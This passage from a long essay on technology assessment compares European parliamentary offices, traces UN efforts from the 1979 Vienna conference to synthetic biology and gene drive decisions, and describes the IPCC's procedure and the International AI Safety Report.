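Congress had wanted its own experts because the President's agencies had so many, and European legislators had much the same complaint. The French parliament created an assessment office, OPECST, after debating large government programmes for nuclear power, space and cable in the early 1980s. According to OPECST, parliament had concluded from these debates that it could not judge the programmes. But most European governments depend on a majority in parliament, so the members who gain most from independent advice are usually in opposition and lack the votes to create an office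 by themselves.

The German debate fits this pattern. TAB's *About us* traces the German office to a 1973 motion by the Christian Democrats, then in opposition. They returned to power in 1982, but parliament did not decide until November 1989, after two commissions of inquiry. The Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit of about 15 people inside parliament, and the Greens wanted a foundation run jointly by members and outside experts. The governing parties voted to hire an outside institution instead.

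*Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* (Hennen and Nierling 2015) distinguishes two aims of technology assessment: expert analysis for legislators and public debate. Congress had designed its office mainly to provide analysis. Public debate mattered much more to the Europeans, and several of the new bodies had a duty to inform the public as well as parliament. The European bodies were also far smaller than the American office. Britain's has 13 permanent staff.

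### Four national designs and a European panel

The technology assessment bodies of France (OPECST), Germany (TAB), Britain (POST), the Netherlands (the Rathenau Institute) and the European Parliament (STOA) differ on the five design questions.

| Body | Who chooses the subject? | Who judges? | Facts and values | Power of the finding | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST | Leaders or committees of either house | Members of parliament | Members add their own recommendations | Advisory, but written for use in bills and budgets | Can read reports and follow some hearings |
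| TAB | All parties, by consensus | Researchers under contract | Researchers state their value judgements and offer options | Advisory | Can read reports; citizens sometimes take part |
| POST | Staff, advised by a board | Staff and doctoral students | Evidence and rival views, without recommendations | Advisory | Can read briefings |
| Rathenau Institute | The institute's own board | Its researchers | Researchers discuss values openly | Advisory | Debate is part of the institute's mission |
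| STOA | A panel of members | Mostly outside researchers | Researchers offer policy options | Advisory | Can read studies and attend events |

In France, politicians assess technologies themselves. OPECST, which parliament created by a unanimous vote in 1983, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators. For each subject it appoints one or two of them as rapporteurs, preferably pairing a deputy with a senator, the left with the right and a man with a woman. The rapporteurs begin with a feasibility study, then hold hearings, visit installations and hire consultants. They can investigate any state agency and see its papers, except those on military matters or state security. A council of 24 experts advises them, but OPECST says the conclusions are the work of parliamentarians.

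Legislators are more likely to use a report that one of them has written. But a legislator who writes a report may have an interest in its subject, such as a nuclear plant in the constituency. Pairing an author from the left with one from the right is little protection when both sides agree, and for decades the main French parties of left and right both supported nuclear power.

In Germany, politicians choose the subjects of technology assessments and approve the final reports, but leave the analysis to researchers. Any committee or party group can propose a subject to TAB, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag. A group with one member from each party selects subjects by consensus, and the research committee confirms the choice. TAB's researchers then commission expert reports, hold workshops and write a final report, which the committee must approve before parliament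 publishes it. Because every party has agreed to the study, TAB can hope that they will all argue from the same facts.

Because the list needs consensus, one party can also keep an awkward subject off it. That party would hardly have to explain why, since most proposals fail anyway. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, in which the offices in a European network describe themselves, reports that in one round members suggested nearly 70 subjects and TAB had room for 12.

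Parliament signed the first contract in 1990 with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, whose name alone might have made critics of nuclear power suspicious. TAB's staff therefore needed to be independent of both their employer and parliament, and they take instructions from neither. The centre's successor, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is under contract until August 2028.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with funding from donations, and parliament took over the cost in 1993. It mostly writes short briefings called POSTnotes. Bennett describes how his staff produce one in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026). They rank proposed subjects by usefulness to members, timing, complexity and overlap with the parliamentary libraries' work, then discuss the shortlist with a board of legislators and scientists. A doctoral student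 on a 13-week fellowship usually does much of the research. The student spends the first three weeks reading the literature and defining the scope, interviews at most 15 people and finishes a draft with a supervisor by week eight. The main text may not exceed 3,600 words.

Thirteen weeks is enough time to summarise what researchers know and where they disagree, but not to do much original analysis. In his paper on missile defence, Ashton Carter drew his own conclusions from a Soviet rocket's burn time, whereas a POSTnote on the subject would have reported other physicists' conclusions.

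Other parliamentary offices have nevertheless begun to produce shorter, faster studies. Full studies by France's OPECST take six to eighteen months and run to several hundred pages. Between 2017 and 2022 it also published 33 four-page notes, each written in four to eight weeks, which the Assemblée nationale acknowledges were modelled on British practice. Germany's TAB now offers short studies too.

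The Dutch government founded the Rathenau Institute in 1986 under another name. It was later renamed after G. W. Rathenau, a physicist who had led an official inquiry into the effects of microelectronics. The education ministry funds it, and it belongs to the national academy of sciences. Its board sets the programme, so the institute can study subjects that no party has asked about, and its researchers advise parliament and take part in public debate. Of the five institutions, it is the closest to the independent establishments that Bertrand de Jouvenel preferred, although it receives a public grant. Members of parliament also have the least reason to attend to its work, because none of them has to request or approve a study.

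STOA (Scientific and Technological Options Assessment) combines French and German features. Members of the European Parliament have run it since 1987. They choose the subjects and supervise the studies, which outside researchers usually write. The panel grew from 15 members to 24 in the 2010s, which EPTA presents as a sign of demand.

### Generative AI in five offices

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes fluent answers to questions. All five bodies have studied this kind of artificial intelligence or the rules for it, so their work can be compared.

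TAB was the quickest, publishing a background paper in April 2023 that explained how such programs work and what they might change, especially in education and research. The research committee held a public hearing on the subject that month. POST issued two briefings in the winter of 2023–24, one explaining the technology and the other the policy questions. Neither recommended a course of action to members. The interior ministry commissioned the Rathenau Institute's study, which came out in December 2023. The Dutch government published its policy on generative AI the following month.

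OPECST was the slowest office and took the most definite position. Its November 2024 report made 18 recommendations, some of them for the AI summit that France was to host three months later. The rapporteurs wanted the United Nations to take charge of the international governance of AI. A British or German office could not have made such a proposal without offending some of the parties it served.

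STOA's work was the most closely connected to a bill. In 2022, while members of the European Parliament were still amending the European Commission's draft AI Act, STOA published a study of how the draft treated public and private bodies differently.

The comparison suggests that the length of a report affects speed more than the type of office does. TAB answered first because it wrote a short paper, even though it is run by an outside institute, which might seem the furthest from parliament's timetable. It also had to choose between answering early and giving an answer that would stay current. ChatGPT was five months old when TAB reported, and TAB has since started a project on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

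### Shared work in the EPTA network

The offices exchange their work through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), founded in 1990 under the patronage of the European Parliament's president. EPTA's *Organisational rules* require a full member to work in Europe, serve a parliament, have its own budget and secretariat, and be able to deal with scientific subjects. A body that does not meet all of these conditions can become an associate, which takes part in everything but cannot vote on the governing council. EPTA's presidency changes every year.

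In 2015 the EPTA network had 16 members, including three associates. EPTA now says it has 23, although its *Full Members* lists 24, of which 14 are full members and ten are associates. Spain and Luxembourg are among the newer full members. The associates include the US Government Accountability Office and bodies in Chile, Japan and South Korea.

Each year the members write a joint report. For *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, published in 2024, 19 of them answered the same questions about political campaigns, the use of AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of the technology. They reported, for example, whether anyone in their country had used AI in campaigning and whether this had caused controversy. The Norwegian Board of Technology, which held the presidency, wrote a summary, and representatives of 27 parliaments were due to discuss the report in Oslo that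 October.

EPTA's 2025 report, *Transforming the Energy Mix*, had chapters from 20 members on changes in energy supply. OPECST presented it in Paris on 13 October. The report describes its summary as a synthesis of "recurring themes, differences, and similarities" in the members' policies, and it does not recommend an energy mix.

Under EPTA's rules, three or more members can start a joint project if the others may join, and only the participants are responsible for the result. Members would find a common judgement hard to reach and even harder to defend to their own parliaments. For example, France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and Austria has banned nuclear power stations since 1978. If EPTA had recommended more reactors or fewer, at least one member would have had to explain to its parliament why it had signed a report against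 national policy. Either recommendation would also have been difficult for POST, which does not recommend policies.

Members can still learn from comparing 20 countries' answers, for instance that a neighbour has already tried a measure they are considering. But nobody in the network is responsible for saying which country has judged the evidence correctly.

The theme for 2026 was sustainable urban mobility. Members reported which measures their countries had tried, what evidence there was that these changed how people travel, and how citizens had taken part. They met in Athens on 2 and 3 November, and Greece handed the presidency to Luxembourg for 2027. In April, the directors had compared how their offices use AI tools.

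### Do the reports change laws?

It is difficult to tell whether an assessment has influenced legislation. As EPTA concedes in several entries of its comparative table, bills seldom cite the studies behind them, and legislators hear from many sources besides an assessment office. TAMI, a European research project that published its results in 2004, proposed looking for effects on what people know, what they think and what they do, of which only the last can show up in a law.

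Ouimet and colleagues drew a similar distinction in a 2023 systematic review of research on legislatures, which Bennett summarises. Members may use evidence to make a decision, to think about a problem, or to support a position for strategic reasons. The third use makes citation counts an unreliable measure of influence, because a member who changed his vote after reading a report and a member who searched it for a convenient sentence may both quote it.

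Most of the available figures come from the offices themselves. In a 2009 survey, more than 80 per cent of 50 British parliamentarians said they had used POSTnotes more than once in the past year. The two houses had about 1,400 members, and those who liked the briefings were probably more willing to answer. In 2014, STOA surveyed the 15 members of its own panel and a sample of parliamentary staff. The members considered STOA credible but wanted better information and more effort to reach colleagues outside the panel. Their criticism is more informative than their praise because they were judging a body they sat on. TAB counts how often committees discuss its reports and how many new studies they request, which shows that members want its work but not how they use it.

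Tracing a single decision gives better evidence. The Rathenau Institute studied the trade in human body materials, and a documentary made as part of the project, *Baby for Sale*, led the Dutch cabinet to adopt an official position. Officials then began work on the legal problems the study had identified. This is the institute's own account, but an outsider could check the sequence of events.

The clearest case I know of in the French record concerns nuclear waste.

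In 1990 local protests forced the French government to stop looking for a place to bury the country's most radioactive waste, and OPECST took up the subject. Its rapporteur, the Socialist deputy Christian Bataille, delivered his report that December. A law passed a year later largely followed his advice. It ordered up to 15 years of research into deep burial, long-term storage and ways of making the waste less dangerous, after which parliament would return to the question. In 2006 parliament chose deep burial that later generations could reverse.

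The law kept several options open while people learned more, as David Collingridge had advised. Bataille also steered the bill through the National Assembly, so nobody can separate his report's influence from his own. Because the government had already halted the search and needed a way out, OPECST probably had more effect on the law's contents than on the decision to legislate.

A stricter test would compare subjects an office assessed with similar ones it turned down. TAB's long list of rejected proposals might make this possible in Germany. But members probably choose subjects on which they already expect to act, which would make the assessments look more influential than they were.

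*Only impact counts*, a 2026 article, treats impact as partly created by evaluators through the indicators they choose. This is a useful warning, since an office that counts downloads will seem most influential when it writes about popular subjects. But whether a law would have been different without a report is still a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer.

### Why some offices closed

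By 2013 the Flemish parliament had closed its Institute Society and Technology, and Denmark's government had ended its grant to the Danish Board of Technology. Hennen and Nierling show that the two bodies faced opposite objections. Flemish politicians argued that a parliament should not pay for research, which others were already doing. The Danish ministry wanted the money for strategic research and argued that the board did none. Because an assessment office works between science and politics, people who want to cut its budget can always say that it belongs on the other side.

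Such an office also has few natural allies. The Flemish institute's former director said that "independence also means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble". The American office had closed partly because it had so few allies.

Most of the offices that lasted have someone with a reason to keep them. OPECST's members would lose their own positions and powers if they closed it. POST is a small part of the House of Commons' research staff, alongside a library that every member uses. In Germany, all the parties choose TAB's subjects, so none can easily call it an opponent's tool.

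The Rathenau Institute's survival is harder to explain, because it depends on a ministry's grant, as the Danish board did. Its place in the academy of sciences may have helped, since nobody could easily claim that it did no research. This explanation is plausible, but two European closures are too few to confirm it.

Politics may also matter. Pierre Delvenne and colleagues, whose study of Belgium Hennen and Nierling discuss, argue that left-wing and green politicians have been the main supporters of technology assessment, and that it loses its force when it has to serve every party as a neutral adviser. The first claim does not fit the French and German offices well, since the French office began with a unanimous vote and the German one with a motion from Christian Democrats. The second claim is more persuasive, because TAB needs the agreement of all parties to start a study, and an office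 that depends on such agreement will find it hard to warn the parties about something none of them wants to discuss.

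## Technology assessment at the United Nations since 1979

The European offices advise parliaments in countries that develop many of their own technologies and have agencies to regulate the rest. Most developing countries in the 1970s had few technologies of their own and lacked such agencies. They bought machines, seeds and chemicals from foreign firms, and by the usual estimates they did no more than about 5 per cent of the world's research. In August 1979, governments at the UN Conference on Science and Technology for Development in Vienna adopted a programme to help these countries choose and judge technologies for themselves.

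### Why importers wanted their own assessors

A government without its own engineers and toxicologists depended largely on what the seller told it. Suppliers often sold a factory as a package of machinery, licences, spare parts and technicians, and a buyer that could not assess the parts separately could not tell which ones it needed. American law let manufacturers export pesticides that the US government had banned at home. Even a safe machine could be a bad choice, because one that saved labour in Germany, where wages were high, might put people out of work in a country with few other jobs.

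Inventions could also harm countries that never imported them. In the early 1980s American soft-drink makers replaced sugar with syrup made from maize. Sugar growers in the Philippines and the Caribbean lost much of their market because of this change and American import quotas. The growers had no control over the syrup at any stage, so Collingridge's dilemma of control hardly arose for them. But a few years' warning would have given them time to plant other crops.

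Developing countries had political reasons as well. In 1974 they had persuaded the General Assembly to declare a New International Economic Order, with better terms of trade and easier access to technology. The United Nations report on the Vienna conference treats that declaration as part of the conference's background. The STEPS Centre's *UN Vienna Conference on S&T for Development* describes growing tension with the industrial countries over these demands, and a conference focused on building and funding scientific capacity in poorer countries. One United Nations preparatory paper listed the "choice and assessment of technology" as part of that capacity, alongside training and research funds.

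Developing countries had asked for a fund of $2 billion by 1985. The conference settled on a voluntary interim fund of $250 million for two years, and governments gave well under a quarter of that.

The conference also led to an Intergovernmental Committee open to every member state, and a Centre for Science and Technology for Development in New York to serve it. In December 1979 the United Nations General Assembly told the committee to arrange "early identification and assessment of new scientific and technological developments". The committee was to look for both technologies that might set development back and those that might be especially useful, whereas the American agency Harold Green had proposed would have reported only the dangers.

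### The Advance Technology Alert System

The Centre carried out this task through an Advance Technology Alert System, whose main product was a bulletin. Each issue covered one broad family of technologies, and outside specialists wrote most of the articles. The first issue, in 1984, was about tissue culture, in which a laboratory grows whole plants from small pieces of tissue. A country with modest laboratories could use it to multiply healthy banana plants quickly. But the technique also threatened some poor countries that exported dyes and flavourings, because companies hoped to make these products from plant cells grown in vats.

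The second United Nations bulletin was 147 pages long and covered automation based on microelectronics. Many economists then feared that robots and computer-controlled machines would let rich countries bring factory work home, and that low wages would stop attracting industry. This did not happen, at least in clothing, because machines were bad at handling limp cloth. Bangladesh exported hardly any clothes in 1980 but later built its largest industry on exporting them. A government that gave up on garment factories because of the forecast would have made an expensive mistake.

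Broad subjects suited an organisation with more than 150 member states, nearly all of which had some interest in plants or factories. They were less useful to a minister deciding whether to buy a particular machine, who needed someone in the country to apply the general account to local wages, soils and prices.

The Centre tried to help with this in Africa through a project with the Organisation of African Unity and a German development foundation. According to the Union of International Associations' *Advance Technology Alert System for Africa*, the partners wanted to improve each country's ability to receive and interpret information about new technologies and to forecast their local effects. The aim was sensible because an alert is of little use to a country with nobody to act on it. But no government had to respond to a bulletin, and it is hard to identify a policy that any bulletin changed.

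In 1992 the UN reorganised its secretariat and abolished the Centre as a separate office. The Centre's work moved the next year to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body in Geneva, and a smaller Commission on Science and Technology for Development replaced the Intergovernmental Committee. The same reorganisation ended the independence of the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations, which had studied the firms that sold most of the technology. Developing countries lost two specialised sources of advice at almost the same time.

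UNCTAD continued the bulletin but replaced "Alert" in its title with "Assessment" and published it as large, infrequent books. *Advanced Technology Assessment System, issues 10 autumn 1995* (1995) had 558 pages on information technology. The next volume, *New approaches to science and technology cooperation and capacity building* (1998), had 417 pages by authors who, UNCTAD acknowledged, had contributed voluntarily. *Atas XII* (2000) dealt with how publicly funded research could help spread environmentally sound technologies. By then the editors were more concerned with how countries could obtain technologies than with how the technologies might affect them. The series seems to have ended with that volume.

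Other parts of the UN still examined particular technologies. UNCTAD (1997) cited the work of the Food and Agriculture Organization on farming and the World Health Organization on medicine. An agency with one field can judge a pesticide or a vaccine well, but nobody was responsible for noticing an invention that cut across several fields or fitted none.

### A treaty to evaluate every new technology

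The most ambitious plan to fill this gap came from the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign organisation. In 1998, under an earlier name, it had attacked a patented method for making crops produce sterile seed, which would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year. The group called it "Terminator" technology. The seed company Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell it, and in 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended that governments not approve field trials until they had better evidence. No company has put such seeds on the market.

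The campaigners had won, but their victory covered only one invention, and they expected to have to repeat the effort for nanotechnology and later technologies. They therefore proposed an International Convention on the Evaluation of New Technologies. Under this treaty, a UN body would track new technologies from early research onwards, evaluate their effects on society as well as on health and the environment, and accept or reject them. The proposed Atomic Development Authority would also have had the power to forbid as well as assess, but only for a single technology.

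There is a good argument for a permanent body to assess new technologies, because many effects of a technology cross borders and the countries that suffer them are often the least able to study them. Governments that negotiate a new arrangement for each invention also tend to start late. A permanent body could build up experience, as a drug regulator does.

The hardest part of designing an assessment body is deciding what would trigger an evaluation. The Atomic Development Authority's planners could watch for uranium, because every bomb needed it. Technologies in general have no common ingredient, and their uses are often unclear at the start. A body would have far too much to do if it reviewed every discovery, but if it waited for a recognisable product, it would lose the early start it was created to provide.

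Opponents of a convention can raise three other objections, of which cost is the weakest. Twenty studies a year, each at the top of the US Office of Technology Assessment's price range, would cost $28 million in 2010 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly 1 per cent of the UN's regular budget. But producing new evidence would cost much more, and somebody would have to decide whether governments or inventors paid for it.

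A more serious objection is that assessment can delay useful technologies. In the 2000s mobile phones spread through African villages that had never had a landline. Researchers were still studying whether the phones' radiation caused cancer, and a body that waited for a firm answer might have held the phones back for years. It might also have been unable to learn how useful they were, since people discovered many uses, such as sending money by text message, only after they owned the phones.

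Sovereignty is probably the decisive objection. A government that joined would let foreigners reject a technology that its own scientists had approved and companies wanted to sell. The countries with the most advanced industries would have the most to lose, and a treaty without them would control little. Poorer governments might also object if richer ones used the body to keep useful technologies from them.

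Governments have resisted much weaker proposals. In March 2019 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly, a meeting of environment ministers in Nairobi, to commission a report on geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter global warming. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed the request, and Switzerland withdrew it. The ETC Group (2019), which had people at the meeting, blamed "oil-rich nations". In 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts on reflecting sunlight away from the earth, and again failed to get agreement. Some African governments opposed that plan because they wanted a ban on using the technology and feared that a study would make it look acceptable.

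### What governments agreed to instead

Governments have been more willing to endorse assessment in general. At the Rio+20 conference on sustainable development in June 2012, they recognised the importance of strengthening "research and technology assessment", internationally and in each country, because new technologies might have "unintended negative impacts". The paragraph, one of 283 in the conference's declaration, created no institution, set no deadline and provided no money.

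Another paragraph of the same declaration, which asked UN agencies for ways to help clean technologies spread, had more effect. In 2015 governments created the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, which consists of a team drawn from UN agencies, an annual forum in New York and an online platform, with ten outside experts as advisers. APCTT's *Asia-Pacific Tech Monitor* (2017), a magazine from a UN centre for technology transfer, described the mechanism's work as collaboration and sharing in support of the UN's development goals. The agencies and experts can discuss harmful effects at the forum, but they have no duty to assess a technology before governments or firms adopt it.

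In 2019 two ETC Group staff members used the forum to argue for a UN mechanism to evaluate new technologies. The forum gave them a useful place to speak, but it cannot create such a mechanism or oblige a government to answer them.

UNCTAD returned to the older aim of building capacity inside countries. In the early 2020s it ran pilot assessments of agricultural and energy technologies in Seychelles, South Africa and Zambia. Local officials and researchers took part, and UNCTAD supplied a method and training. This is close to what developing countries had wanted in Vienna, and it avoids the objection about sovereignty because each country makes its own judgement. But three pilots are a small result after four decades, and a country needs permanent staff to assess later technologies.

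Most of UNCTAD's advice on technology is still about adopting it. Since 1998 it has reviewed countries' science policies at their request. It also publishes an index of how ready each country is for advanced technologies, in which sub-Saharan Africa ranks lowest. According to UNCTAD, the index combines internet use and equipment, skills, research, industrial activity and access to finance. A country could therefore score well without having anyone responsible for assessing whether a technology would do harm.

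### Synthetic biology under the biodiversity convention

The UN's longest attempt to assess a developing technology has taken place under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty about nature that governments opened for signature in 1992. The convention has 196 parties, but the United States, which has the largest biotechnology industry, is not one of them. In 2010, campaigners first pressed the parties to consider synthetic biology, in which scientists redesign organisms or their parts for a purpose, such as making yeast produce a drug.

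The parties meet every two years or so. Between 2014 and 2024 their main decisions on the subject were these:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Created an expert group and urged governments to take a precautionary approach |
| 2016 | Accepted a working definition of synthetic biology as a starting point |
| 2018 | Set conditions for releasing gene drives and agreed that regular horizon scanning was needed |
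| 2022 | Established a horizon-scanning process with its own expert group |
| 2024 | Ordered a plan for building capacity and a new expert group, without explicitly continuing the scanning |

Governments and organisations nominate the experts, and the treaty's secretariat selects a group with members from every region. Members include people from universities, companies, campaign groups and indigenous communities. The early groups drew on an online forum, then met for a few days and wrote a report. Delegates to a scientific committee turn such a report into a draft decision for the full conference. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so in practice the conference needs consensus to decide them.

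The 2016 definition of synthetic biology shows how hard it is to say what an expert group should assess. The decision, reproduced on the UN treaty website InforMEA, defines the field as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology", which is broad enough to include much ordinary genetic engineering. The experts had reported in 2015 that the organisms then in use were similar to the genetically modified organisms already covered by an international agreement, the Cartagena Protocol. Governments could therefore keep using the protocol's rules to assess each organism's risks, though the experts were less sure about some organisms at an early stage of research.

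### Gene drives

The experts' most important early work was on gene drives. Normally a parent passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. An engineered gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population carry an ideal gene drive, which does the insects no harm, and that the insects mate at random. A parent passes on an ordinary copy only if both of its own copies are ordinary. The share of ordinary copies is therefore squared each generation, falling from 99 per cent to 98, then 96, then 92. After eight generations, which can take less than a year, only about 8 per cent of copies are ordinary. A normal gene with no advantage would still be at about 1 per cent. Real drives work less well, and insects can evolve resistance, but the calculation shows why a drive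 released in a small trial might spread widely.

Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children. If a safe drive prevented a tenth of these deaths, each year of unnecessary delay would mean about 60,000 more deaths. But nobody could be confident of recalling a harmful drive, and it might spread into countries that had refused it. Releasing a drive and delaying it can both have irreversible results, the difficulty Cass Sunstein found in precautionary rules.

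In 2018 campaigners wanted a moratorium on releases. The parties instead called on governments to consider a release only after a scientific assessment of the risks in that particular case, and with measures in place to manage them. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent or approval of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The expert group had concluded that their "free, prior and informed consent" might be warranted, according to the text on InforMEA. This finding clearly influenced the final decision, although "where appropriate" gives governments much discretion.

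The experts' method of gathering opinions was less satisfactory. In 2017 campaigners published emails, obtained under American freedom of information law, showing that a public relations firm had recruited more than 60 people to take part in the convention's online forum. The firm had a $1.6 million grant from the Gates Foundation, which also funded gene drive research. Supporters of a technology are entitled to argue for it, but other participants could not tell that one campaign was behind so many of the contributions. In 2018 the parties adopted a procedure for handling experts' conflicts of interest.

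National governments still make the decisions. In August 2025 Burkina Faso stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research group that had just released genetically modified mosquitoes there. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, though the group hoped to develop one later. The government could stop the project without a finding from the UN, or even against a favourable one.

### A horizon scan that lasted one round

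Gene drives had been under discussion for years before the parties set conditions. Horizon scanning, a regular search for new developments that may soon matter, was meant to bring such subjects to their attention sooner. Delegates disputed even this modest step in 2022. Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia, reports that a few rich and developing countries tried to prevent further work on synthetic biology by raising procedural objections. Others replied that the technology was changing fast and that the parties had already been discussing it for a decade.

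The parties agreed to a process for gathering, organising and assessing information and reporting the results, at first only for the period before their next conference. A new group of experts from several disciplines met in Montreal in 2023 to consider subjects including gene drives, the use of artificial intelligence to design organisms, and vaccines that would spread on their own between wild animals. The experts also reported that developing countries had too small a part in the field, as the Vienna conference had said of science in general.

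The economic effects on those countries are hard to foresee. Campaigners, including the ETC Group, had warned that using engineered yeast to make the malaria drug artemisinin would ruin the Asian and African farmers who grew the plant that is its usual source. The drug company Sanofi began large-scale production with the yeast in 2013. But a glut of the plant pushed the price of artemisinin below $250 a kilogram, while Sanofi charged at least $350. The company made none in 2015 and sold the factory. The warning was reasonable at the time, and growers of another crop may yet be harmed in this way. To foresee this outcome, an assessor would have had to study the market for the plant as closely as the yeast.

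At their conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity did not explicitly continue the scanning process. *COP16* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim 2024), written for Third World Network, called the result "disappointingly hollow" but noted that assessment would continue at a reduced scale. The Convention's secretariat was to draft a plan for sharing knowledge and technology and building countries' capacity, if it had the money. According to InforMEA, the 2014 decision had set the same condition for the first expert group. An assessment body can hardly provide regular early warning if it must find funds before each meeting.

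The new experts on synthetic biology met in Montreal from 19 to 22 May 2026. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), their task included identifying the technology's benefits and the possible good and bad effects of its latest developments. Third World Network wanted the plan to put regulation first. In a briefing for delegates, *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), it asked for help with assessing risks, governing the technology and compensating people for damage, especially in developing countries.

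Delegates considered the plan in Nairobi that summer. Inter Press Service reported broad agreement on building capacity and sharing knowledge, but continuing questions about how the Convention on Biological Diversity should respond to fast-moving technologies. The convention's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026) went further and listed synthetic biology among the subjects of "widespread consensus", but Third World Network wrote that major differences remained.

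The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision of 1 August supports the campaigners' account. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets, and the draft has brackets around both "Adopts" and "Takes note of", so delegates had not agreed whether to approve the plan or merely acknowledge it. The word "voluntary" is also in brackets, as is a passage recognising the need for regular horizon scanning, a need the parties had agreed on eight years earlier.

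The parties took up the draft at their next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, which ended on 31 October 2026. They made nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that money for protecting nature dominated the talks. The parties will next meet in Quito in 2028.

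## International scientific panels on AI

In 1988 the UN's weather and environment agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It carries out intergovernmental assessment, which means that it periodically reviews scientific knowledge under a mandate from many governments. People who wanted a similar body for artificial intelligence often named the IPCC as their model. Two such projects now exist, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both publish much faster than the IPCC, and governments do not approve their text.

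### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors, who are unpaid, read published studies and judge what they show. Its 195 members are governments, and each report goes through six steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists. A bureau of scientists, whom governments have elected, then selects the authors, as the InterAcademy Partnership explains.
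3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors revise the draft, and both experts and governments comment on the new version.
5. The authors finish the report and a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments comment on the summary.
6. Delegates meet the leading authors for about a week, go through the summary line by line and agree on every sentence.

The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* calls this last step "approval". Delegates only "accept" the much longer chapters. According to the IPCC (2024), this means that they consider the chapters "comprehensive, objective and balanced" without having debated each line. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments. Review editors, who did not write the chapter, check how the authors handled comments. If scientists still differ significantly, the IPCC (2024) rules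 require an annex describing the disagreement.

The authors also use fixed terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. Readers can therefore choose their own standard of proof. A cautious government can act on a finding that is only likely, while another can wait for near certainty. The British advisers who assessed lead in 1988 did not give ministers this choice.

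Line-by-line approval makes the findings harder for governments to dismiss, because their own delegates agreed to the words. In 1995 delegates accepted that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate", although some oil exporters had fought the wording. Two years later governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. But governments can still object to a report after approving its summary. In October 2018 all the members approved the summary of a report on global warming of 1.5°C, and that December the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented the UN climate talks from "welcoming" the report.

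Delegates can leave things out more easily than they can insert a falsehood, because the authors can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support. In 2014 delegates removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, leaving them only in the chapters. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how large emitters and oil producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened a summary in 2023.

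The procedure is also slow, with a full cycle of reports taking six or seven years. Late in 2025, governments could not agree on when the next reports were due. Many wanted them in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted longer to read the drafts (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Such intervals are workable for climate science because its main conclusions change slowly. But an AI report outlined six years before the summer of 2026 would have been planned more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

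### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 26 other countries attended, along with the European Union. The summit led to a report on the state of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

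Bengio's task was to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them, without recommending policies. General-purpose AI means systems, such as ChatGPT, that can perform many kinds of task. A team of writers drafts the text, with administrative support from Britain's AI Security Institute. For the first full edition, 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser to comment on drafts. Governments could therefore criticise the report, but the experts, none of whom worked for an AI company, kept full control of its content.

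AI research moves too quickly for the writers to rely only on journals, since many important results first appear as unreviewed papers or company announcements. The writers judge such a source by how original and influential it is and how openly its authors describe their methods and limitations. This is less reliable than waiting for other laboratories to repeat a result, but the system may be obsolete by the time they do.

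An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, in January 2025. It divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The experts found that some harms were already well established, including scams, fake sexual images, biased or false answers and violations of privacy. The evidence was only partial for large job losses, help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people losing control of AI systems, and experts disagreed much more about these risks.

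The writers had stopped adding evidence on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, so Bengio added a note about it at the front of the report. In October and November 2025 his team published two short updates, one on new capabilities and their risks and one on safeguards, because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. The second full edition followed in February 2026. When asked that month what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents that work on their own for extended periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

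### Setting up the UN panel

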